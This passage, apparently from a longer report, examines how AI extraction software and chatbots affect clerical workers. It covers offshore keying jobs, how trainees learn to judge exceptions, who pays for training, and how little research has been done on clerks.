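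This is the closest evidence here to a follow-up of clerks in the AI era. It is reassuring within its scope, but it covers chatbots rather than software that reads claims.

Earnings grew 12 points faster for people who switched, but this gap is also easy to overrate. Most workers in the comparison group stayed where they were, and people who change jobs often do so for a raise. Moving to better-paid occupations accounts for about 3 of the 12 points.

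Workers would not share such gains equally, either. In an earlier survey of 18,000 Danish workers, Humlum and Vestergaard (2024), in *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, found that women were 16 percentage points less likely than men to have used ChatGPT for work. If chatbots help people get office jobs, men may have received more of that help, even though women hold most of those jobs.

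### Jobs lost in India and the Philippines

Some clerks who process American and British documents work in India or the Philippines, either for contractors or in offices that banks and insurers own. None of the payroll, census, résumé or tax studies described so far covers them.

Suppose a US insurer has 60 clerks in Ohio and pays a contractor in Manila for 200 data-entry keyers. Software takes over the work of 120 keyers, and the insurer cuts the contract to match. This eliminates 46 percent of the jobs across the two countries. The insurer's payroll still shows 60 clerks, so a study comparing it with insurers that didn't buy the software will find no effect on jobs. US statistics record only a drop in imported services.

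Offshore work is a likely early target for automation, since companies have already standardised it. Ending a contract is also simpler than dismissing staff, because the contractor handles any redundancies.

Low wages, however, give offshore jobs some protection. In a hypothetical case where workers handle 60 pages an hour, a US clerk who costs $25 an hour costs 42 cents a page, and a Manila keyer billed at $6 an hour costs 10 cents. The most accurate extraction system in the test by Zhang and colleagues cost about 8 cents a page. At that price, the software is much cheaper than the US clerk but only slightly cheaper than the Manila keyer, and the cost of checking its output could erase the difference. An insurer might then automate its domestic work and keep the offshore contract until software prices fall further.

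AI could also move jobs abroad. If it helps inexperienced clerks settle cases that used to need experienced ones, an insurer might send those cases to Manila along with its data entry. US records would then show job losses in a clerical occupation exposed to AI, and researchers could easily mistake relocation for automation.

### How would juniors learn to judge exceptions?

A senior claims handler knows what an ordinary plumber's invoice looks like because she has read thousands of them. If software reads the ordinary ones, her successor will see only the odd ones and may not learn what is normal. The accountants who made the best use of AI in Choi and Xie's study had learned the trade before the software existed, which fits this worry. But experienced accountants have also spent years dealing with clients and being corrected by their bosses, so the study doesn't show that data entry taught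 them the trade.

The usual reply is that the routine work taught juniors very little. A junior auditor who matches 2,000 invoices a year, 1 percent of them wrong, sees 20 errors. A trainee who works through 300 exceptions, a third of them wrong, sees 100 errors in much less time. If a senior colleague explains each one, the trainee may well learn faster than juniors used to.

Trainees can learn from the review queue only if it contains the right cases. If the system sends them only low-confidence items, they never see its high-confidence errors, which are the hardest to catch. Employers could add completed cases and planted errors to the queue, but reviewing these takes staff time without clearing any work.

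Paying for the training may be harder than designing it. Suppose a trainee costs a firm $60,000 a year and does routine work worth $45,000, for a net cost of $15,000. If software can do the same work for $5,000, the net cost rises to $55,000. A rival can then hire the trained person without having paid for the training. Each firm therefore has reason to leave training to others, even though all of them will need experienced reviewers in ten years. The Big Four still planned to take on at least 1,000 juniors each in 2026, so the largest firms haven't given up on training.

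Long before language models, Cabot Bank successfully retrained its exceptions clerks to handle every kind of problem. But these clerks already knew the bank's cheques from their earlier, narrower jobs, so their success is weak evidence about whether beginners could be trained to do the same work.

More recent training has mostly been about the tools. Humlum and Vestergaard found that 39 percent of Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots offered training in them. But about 35 percent of the new tasks that workers attributed to chatbots involved checking output or compliance, and learning to prompt a chatbot doesn't teach someone to notice when a claim looks wrong. The survey didn't measure whether workers got better at judging their cases.

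Clerks may never have had a career ladder to lose. Beth Livingston, a management professor at the University of Iowa, describes clerical jobs as an entry point to careers for people without degrees. But The Irish Times quotes the view that, in the past, someone who started in a clerical job would "never really cross over to the managerial ladder". It adds that clerical workers are still less likely than others to get help developing new skills. If clerks rarely moved up, a trainee accountant has more to lose from the end of routine work than a claims clerk does, because the accountant's routine work led to more senior jobs.

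### How little research looks at clerks

Livingston also argues that researchers know very little about how technology affects clerical workers' daily lives. She looked through hundreds of papers and rarely found more than a handful a year on AI and clerical workers, according to *Few studies have examined the impact of AI* (2026), a news release from her university's Tippie College of Business.

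The February 2026 release describes a review by Livingston, Pennathur and colleagues that appeared in a journal in November 2024, with publication counts that stop in 2023. The team searched two databases, found 316 papers in one and 565 in the other, and counted how often keywords appeared. Publications rose in the 1980s, as computers reached offices, and again around 2019 and 2020. The release links the second rise to research on remote work during the pandemic.

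Even these totals overstate how much of the research concerns clerks, because the search evidently picked up papers that have nothing to do with office workers. In the first database, "office buildings" appeared 25 times, "mobile robots" 20 times, and "agricultural robots" 15 times, as often as "ergonomics".

The review by Pennathur and colleagues found that researchers had paid more attention to smart buildings and robots than to office workers' professional development. It probably undercounts economics research, because most of the papers it found were in computer science, engineering and ergonomics. It also predates nearly all the payroll and résumé studies of generative AI. Those studies have added a good deal of evidence about employment, but they don't follow clerks through retraining or into their next jobs.
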